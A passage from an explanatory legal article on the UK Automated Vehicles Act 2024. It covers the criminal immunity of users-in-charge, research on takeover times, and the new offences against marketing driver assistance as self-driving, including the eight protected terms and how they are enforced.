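Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver except where the immunity applies. Helen needs a licence and insurance, must be able to see well enough, and must stay within the drink and drug limits. She must also make sure children wear seat belts and any load is secure. After a crash, the car should stop itself, but Helen must exchange details and report the accident.

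The UK government says the person in the driving seat can use the built-in screen, because it will switch off when the car issues a transition demand, but cannot use her mobile phone. Ministers can change such rules later, and the government has asked whether it should lift any of the existing bans.

The Act also creates an offence of using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state. It applies if, when the user engaged the feature, it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user that the vehicle's condition made it dangerous to use in that way. The Law Commissions had in mind cases like *R v Crossman*, in which a driver set off with a badly secured load that fell and killed a pedestrian. Today that would be causing death by dangerous driving, but users-in-charge will be immune from that offence. Without the new offence, they could have been prosecuted only for a minor one, with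 a maximum fine of £2,500 for most vehicles. The new offence does not cover a tyre that fails ten miles into the journey unless the danger was obvious at the start.

Somebody who leaves the driving seat empty could instead commit the section 53 offence of using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight. Anyone who causes or permits them to do so could also commit the offence. The accused has a defence if they prove that they did not know the relevant facts and could not reasonably have been expected to know them. This might help a blind passenger who thought a friend was in the driving seat.

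These two offences will be in sections 3C and 34B of the Road Traffic Act 1988. Each carries up to two years in prison. Under sections 3D and 34C, the maximum rises to five years if the vehicle causes serious injury and to life if it causes death.

Two smaller changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The offence of tampering with a vehicle now covers self-driving equipment and its software, and the offence of fitting dangerous parts now covers software too.

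The immunity is only criminal, so it does not determine who pays the victims. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that victims can claim directly from the vehicle's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

### Why the Law Commissions wanted the immunity

The argument for the immunity follows from the self-driving test, which a car passes only if nobody has to watch the road. If the state tells the person in the driving seat that they need not watch, it cannot fairly prosecute them for missing something. The law firm DAC Beachcroft added in its response to the Law Commissions that users who feared prosecution would feel obliged to monitor the car anyway, and would lose the main benefit of owning it.

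The commissions were also sceptical about asking users to step in without a transition demand. Under an international classification of driving automation, some users are expected to notice an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre, and steer to the side of the road. The commissions said that even attentive drivers often panic and brake hard when a tyre bursts. Someone who has just looked up from a film is likely to do worse, and the car would probably handle the burst tyre better.

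### Whether a distracted person can take over in time

Some people who responded to the commissions doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without much more than ten seconds' notice. They feared that users would tire from having nothing to do and lose their skills as they drove less. The commissions admitted that the evidence was too uncertain to specify a time.

How long drivers need to take back control safely is still uncertain. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. One of these analysed 520 takeover cases and found that the average time varied from 0.69 seconds in one study to 19.79 in another, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. These times run only until the driver's first deliberate action, such as pressing the brake, and a person can do that before they have worked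 out where the other cars are. Ten seconds may therefore be less generous than it sounds beside the overall average. A minority of drivers also take much longer than average, and they matter most for safety.

In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended time was between 5 and 15 seconds. Allowing much longer may not help, because drivers can mistake an early warning for a false alarm. The reviewers suggest that cars should predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. This might well be safer, but it would make the law harder to follow, because Helen's immunity would end at a different moment each time.

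Most of this research uses simulators, which may not reproduce the boredom of an hour on the M1. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) tested 37 people with 4, 8 or 12 seconds' warning. They worked on visual tasks while the car drove, saw a countdown, and took over by pressing a red button. In another 2025 simulator experiment, *Highly automated driving*, people who might be reading on a side screen had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. Participants in both studies knew to expect a request to take over, and pressing a button is much easier than merging into traffic.

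*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, also from 2025, tested people who had been allowed to sleep in a reclined seat and gave them 30 seconds to take over. British users will have to stay awake, but some will surely doze off during a film, and a ten-second period would give them a third of that time.

Prosecuting people will not make them react faster, so removing the immunity would not solve the problem. Safety also should not depend on Helen, because the car has to cope if she does not respond. The Law Commissions expected it at least to make a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. A substantial minority of respondents wanted it to get out of the traffic first, but the commissions thought this unrealistic on motorways without a hard shoulder, where human drivers cannot always manage it either.

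These replies justify giving Helen immunity better than they justify taking it away after ten seconds. If she needs fourteen seconds to get her bearings, she could face prosecution for a stop in a live lane that the regulator approved in advance. Ministers have not yet decided how long the period will be. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* leaves handovers to the wider rules, not the draft safety principles. According to TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched*, the government planned to consult on those rules, once drafted, in the second half of 2026.

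### Proving that the car was driving

If a speed camera photographs Helen's car doing 90, the picture won't show whether she or the car was driving. Under section 51(2), anyone who relies on the immunity must prove that the person was a user-in-charge at the time, and that no transition period following a valid demand had run out.

If Helen argues that the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response, the milder rule applies, and the prosecution must disprove that defence once there is some evidence for it. Section 51 does not require her to disprove the exceptions for parking, tolls and interference, so the prosecution would presumably have to prove them.

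The heavier burden makes it harder for speeding owners of such cars to blame the software. But the usual reason for making the accused prove something is that they have the evidence, as a company accused of hiding test results does. Helen's evidence is in the car's log, which the company may control. The company also has an interest in the log showing that Helen was driving, because it may face a penalty if the car was driving and probably will not if she was.

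The milder rule would also have been fairer here. Helen would still have to point to something that suggested the car was driving, and the authorities can obtain the log much more easily than she can.

Ministers can make data-sharing rules for companies, which could remove much of the difficulty, and the UK government has suggested that regulations could also require information to be given to owners and users. But the Act does not guarantee Helen a copy of the log. The offence of giving false safety information would not help her much either, because it covers what a company tells the Secretary of State, not what it sends to her solicitor.

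## The offences of marketing driver assistance as self-driving

Suppose Helen's neighbour, Martin, owns a car that steers, brakes and keeps its distance on the motorway. The advert called it self-driving, so he starts a film too. But the Secretary of State has not authorised his car, and its features are only driver assistance, so Martin is still the driver. If the car runs into a queue at roadworks while he is watching, he has no immunity and could go to prison for dangerous driving.

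Part 4 of the Act creates two offences that apply to those who market vehicles. The protected terms offence in section 78 bans businesses from using certain words to market unauthorised vehicles. The confusion offence in section 79 covers any marketing, whatever its wording, that is likely to confuse road users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself.

### How many people make Martin's mistake

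The UK government relied mainly on three surveys when it consulted on the list of words in June 2025. Thatcham Research, a car safety research centre, commissioned the first in 2018 with the safety-rating organisations Euro NCAP and Global NCAP. It covered 1,567 car owners in seven countries and found that 71% of them, and 53% of those in the UK, believed they could already buy a car that drives itself. The survey also found that 34% would be tempted to text while using driver assistance, and 11% would be tempted to nap briefly. Thatcham repeated the survey in 2022 with 2,000 UK car owners and found that 52% still believed they could buy a self-driving car, rising to 77% among those aged 17 to 25.

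In 2023 the Department for Transport published a survey of 4,027 people that asked whether a vehicle could legally drive itself in the UK. Half were unsure, 26% thought it could and 24% thought it could not.

*What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports a newer survey, carried out by Ipsos for the department in March 2025. Only 25% of its 2,186 respondents wrongly thought self-driving cars were on sale, and another 22% did not know. This does not show that people have become better informed since 2022, because Ipsos worded the question differently and surveyed adults in general, not just car owners. Experience of driver assistance did not seem to help, as 34% of people who had driven a car with it thought self-driving cars were on sale, compared with 16% of those who had not.

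It is harder to show that marketing causes the confusion. The best evidence is that people were wrong more often about some brand names than others. When Ipsos asked how much attention a driver must pay, 44% answered wrongly for Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" and 26% for Ford's "BlueCruise", although both are driver assistance. But nearly half said they did not know what BlueCruise required. Among those who gave an answer, 57% were wrong about Full Self-Driving and 49% about BlueCruise, so the name probably matters, but less than the first pair of figures suggests.

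The government also cited a collision in China in March 2025 that killed three students and involved a Xiaomi car using a mode called "Navigation on Autopilot". The Chinese authorities then told manufacturers not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving. The government presented the crash as an example of driver confusion, though its account includes no evidence of what the driver believed.

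### The eight protected terms

Section 78 leaves the list of words to regulations. Ministers made these in July 2026, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) sets out the eight terms:

- automated
- automated driving
- autonomous
- autonomous driving
- drive autonomously
- drive itself
- driverless
- self-driving

The offence also covers other grammatical forms of the listed terms, such as "drives itself" and "self-driven". Section 78(9) extends it to anything that people would be likely to mistake for a listed term, so a business cannot avoid the offence by changing a letter or two.

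"Automated" and "autonomous" are protected terms only when they describe the whole vehicle or its overall driving capability, because the industry also uses them for many parts. A manufacturer can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking" or automated windscreen wipers, but not an "autonomous hatchback". The government's 2025 draft mentioned only the vehicle as a whole. Adding overall driving capability should stop a company from arguing that it was describing what the car can do rather than the car itself.

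Until ministers can authorise vehicles, section 81(5) allows businesses to use the terms for vehicles listed under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018.

### What prosecutors have to prove

For the protected terms offence, the UK Parliament required five things:

1. Somebody used a protected term, or caused or permitted its use, in connection with promoting or supplying a road vehicle.
2. They were acting in the course of business.
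3. They directed the term at an end-user or potential end-user of the vehicle.
4. It was reasonable to expect that such a person in Great Britain would come across it.
5. The vehicle was not authorised, or not of a kind for which the regulations allow that term.

An end-user is someone who uses the vehicle on the road for reasons other than the business of developing, making or selling it. An investor reading a prospectus and an academic at a conference are not end-users, so companies can still use the term "autonomous vehicles" with them. Section 78(3) applies similar rules to equipment, including software that an owner adds later.

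A business can commit the offence just by using a restricted term in its marketing. Prosecutors do not have to show that it meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. This makes the offence easy to prove and the rule easy to follow, but it also makes some honest statements illegal. In the government's view, a company commits the offence if it truthfully says in a television advert that it has applied for authorisation for a car "to allow it to drive itself", because viewers may remember only the last few words.

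The government says that a company cannot call an unauthorised car "self-driving" even if it adds that the car works under human supervision. The Ipsos figures only partly support this position. Adding "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" cut the share of people who thought the driver need pay no attention at all from 12% to 4%. But the total share who answered wrongly stayed at 44%, because more people thought that the driver need only be ready to take over sometimes.

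The confusion offence is broader. It covers any business communication made in promoting or supplying any product or service, if it is aimed at road users and likely to confuse them about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A film of a driver asleep at the wheel might be enough, even without words. The advert need not be for a car, and the government gives the example of an insurance advert showing an unauthorised model with nobody driving it.

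Under section 79(2), the court must assume that an unauthorised vehicle cannot drive itself safely and legally. A manufacturer therefore cannot call engineers to testify that the car can do so and that the advert was true. Without this rule, a company could skip authorisation and ask a jury to judge the car's safety instead.

### The defences

The accused must prove any defence. Three apply to the protected terms offence:

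- The business did not intend the term to suggest automation, and nobody could reasonably have understood it that way.
- The business aimed the term only at people outside Great Britain, and took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to keep it from people here or to make clear that it was not meant for them.
- The business did not make or supply the vehicle or equipment, another business composed the communication, and the accused neither knew nor had reason to suspect that it would be an offence.

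The confusion offence has a version of the third defence, which mainly helps publishers. It also has a general due diligence defence for a business that did everything reasonable to prevent confusion.

The protected terms offence has no such general defence. Suppose a dealership trains its staff well and checks its adverts, but a new salesman describes an ordinary car as "self-driving" in an email to a customer. The dealership may well have committed the offence, and its precautions would affect only the sentence or the decision whether to prosecute. This is harsh, but a dealer can learn eight terms. Section 79 has a gentler rule for a good reason, since nobody could list everything that might confuse a driver.

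### Lawful and unlawful examples

The government's consultation paper worked through several cases. Its views do not bind the courts.

| What the business does | Lawful? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A hire firm advertises a "self-drive van for hire" | Probably | Customers understand that they will be driving |
| A developer invites the public to ride in a "self-driving trial" with a safety driver | Yes | The passengers do not operate the vehicle, and the safety driver is helping to develop it |
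| A manufacturer's website says its car can drive itself in California | Yes, with care | The manufacturer must take all reasonable steps to make clear that this does not apply in Britain |
| A newspaper prints a manufacturer's advert for a "self-driving" car | Yes, at first | The newspaper loses its defence if it carries on after the regulator warns it |
| A company sells a kit "to make your car self-driving" | No | The offence covers equipment and software |
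| A manufacturer offers existing owners a trial of unauthorised "self-driving software" | No | The owners are end-users, even if the company calls it a trial |
| A company promises "future self-driving capability, subject to regulatory approval" | No | The vehicle is still unauthorised |

The paper understates the legal risk in the safety-driver example. The government says both offences require marketing directed at end-users of the vehicle concerned. Section 78(2) does require this, but section 79 refers to end-users of "a road vehicle", which could mean any vehicle. A poster for a robotaxi trial will reach thousands of people who drive their own cars. If it confuses them about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself, the company might commit the confusion offence even though its passengers only sit in the back. Mentioning the safety driver prominently would be a sensible precaution.

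The paper also says that if a car is not yet on the market, a company could lawfully issue a press release announcing its application for authorisation, because the company would not be promoting or supplying a vehicle. This seems generous, since companies often issue press releases about future models to promote them.

### "Autopilot", "robotaxi" and other omissions

The Law Commissions had recommended a short list of terms: "self-drive", "self-driving", "drive itself", "driverless" and "automated vehicle". The government went somewhat further, and most consultation respondents supported it. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), a summary of Simon Lightwood's letter to the Transport Committee, supporters included major self-driving technology companies, insurers and road safety organisations. The technology companies have an interest in this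 because the label is worth more if their competitors cannot use it for driver assistance.

ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, supported protecting the main terms and their grammatical variants, and warned that words like "autopilot" had already led drivers to overestimate what their cars could do. The trade body techUK said the restrictions were meant to ensure accurate advertising and public information. ITS UK (2025), which represents the transport technology industry, agreed with protecting terms but worried that doing so could cause confusion. It pointed out that vehicles will arrive in stages with different abilities, and that people will encounter self-driving buses, taxis and lorries as well as cars.

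The Ipsos survey gives some support to that worry. When asked about "a self-driving car", 31% of people thought the driver would have to pay full attention. Reserving the term for authorised vehicles will not correct that misunderstanding.

Moss and colleagues suggested that ministers consider protecting brand names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". They also included "Cruise Control", which is harder to defend because manufacturers could then use a name that drivers have known for decades only if the car could drive itself.

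"Autopilot" is harder to judge. The American road safety regulator has said that the name may lead drivers to think the system is more capable than it is. The British government acknowledged this in 2025, but thought that a company might be able to use the name without misleading people, and that the real problem could be the combined effect of the name, the adverts and the car's design. Ministers left the name off the final list, so prosecutors would have to show in each case that the marketing was likely to confuse people. This is fairer to a manufacturer that explains its system well, but it also allows companies to keep using a name that 42% of Ipsos's respondents misunderstood.

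Some respondents wanted ministers to protect the terms "robotaxi" and "AI driver". Solicitors Journal's *New regulations protect terms for vehicles* reports that Lightwood left both to the confusion offence but promised to watch for new terms. The government had already said it did not want an overly prescriptive list. It may also have mattered that people use "robotaxi" for services with a safety driver, such as the one Uber and Wayve run in London, and that whether the word misleads anyone depends on the rest of the advert. The government also left marketing in Welsh and other languages to the confusion offence, because it had researched only how consumers understand the English terms.

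### Tesla drops "Full Self-Driving" in Europe

The list doesn't need to include "Full Self-Driving" separately, because the name contains "self-driving". Tesla has long used this name for a system that requires constant supervision. In October 2026 it began calling the system "Assisted Driving" in several European countries.

The British offences do not seem to have prompted Tesla to rename Full Self-Driving in Europe. 24matins' *Tesla : un changement de nom pour accélérer l’arrivée de la conduite assistée* (2026) reports that Germany obtained the change and promised in return to support quick approval of the system across Europe. Moon (2026), in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe*, also linked the new name to Tesla's attempt to win approval in more countries. Tesla had already made a similar change in China in May, according to Electrek's *Tesla now calls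 FSD ‘Tesla Assisted Driving’ in China* (2026).

According to the headline of TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe*, the name change also applies in Britain. If so, Tesla has avoided a problem it would soon have faced here. The new name describes the system much more accurately, but people may take a while to change their minds. Of the Ipsos respondents who thought self-driving cars were already on sale, 53% named Tesla when asked which brands' cars could drive themselves. Tesla could still commit the confusion offence if its other marketing suggested that drivers could stop watching the road.

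### Injunctions, prosecutions and fines

Schedule 5 requires the Secretary of State to enforce both offences and gives them the investigatory powers in the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Agencies of the Department for Transport will probably carry out the enforcement.

The mildest formal step is an undertaking, in which the business promises to change its behaviour and the Secretary of State publishes the details. If that fails, or the matter is urgent, the Secretary of State can ask a court for an injunction (in Scotland, an interdict) to stop the marketing. The court does not need evidence that anyone lost money or that the business was careless. If it finds that the business has committed an offence and grants a final injunction, it can also order a corrective statement. A prominent notice telling owners that their cars do not drive themselves might be more useful to Martin than a fine.

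Either offence carries up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. Prosecutors must start a case within three years of the offence or 12 months of discovering it, whichever ends sooner. The Secretary of State cannot prosecute in Scotland.

Directors, managers and similar officers are guilty along with the company if they consented to the offence, connived in it or allowed it to happen through neglect. This is stricter than the rule on false safety information, under which careless senior managers are not liable. Parliament's reason for being stricter about adverts is unclear, since the safety offences carry much longer sentences.

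Under section 81(3), a person can commit either offence anywhere in the world, so a marketing team in Texas can break British law by publishing a web page. Bringing that team before a British court may be difficult. An injunction may be more practical, because the Secretary of State can seek one against anyone who appears to be concerned in the offence, which could include a British subsidiary or dealer.

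The Competition and Markets Authority can fine businesses directly under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which bans misleading commercial practices. Schedule 5 does not give the Secretary of State that power. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) explains that the authority can decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law, order it to compensate customers, and impose a penalty of up to £300,000 or 10% of its global turnover, whichever is higher. This is probably the greater threat to a large car maker, because the authority does not need a criminal conviction and 10% of turnover could be billions of pounds.

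The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's independent advertising regulator, may also act on a misleading advert. It has administered the code for non-broadcast advertising for more than 60 years (ASA, 2025).

### When the offences take effect

The government had hoped to have the list in force by early 2026. Ministers made the regulations on 1 July 2026 and laid them before Parliament on 7 July. Neither House annulled them before the objection period ended on 17 October, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026), and they come into force on 7 January 2027.

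But these regulations only list the protected terms, and ministers must bring the offences into force separately. Morgan Lewis expects commencement regulations to do this for the whole of Part 4 on the same day, while Simmons & Simmons still listed the step as outstanding in late July. Ministers do not appear to have made those regulations by early December. If they miss the date, misusing the listed terms will not yet be an offence in Britain.
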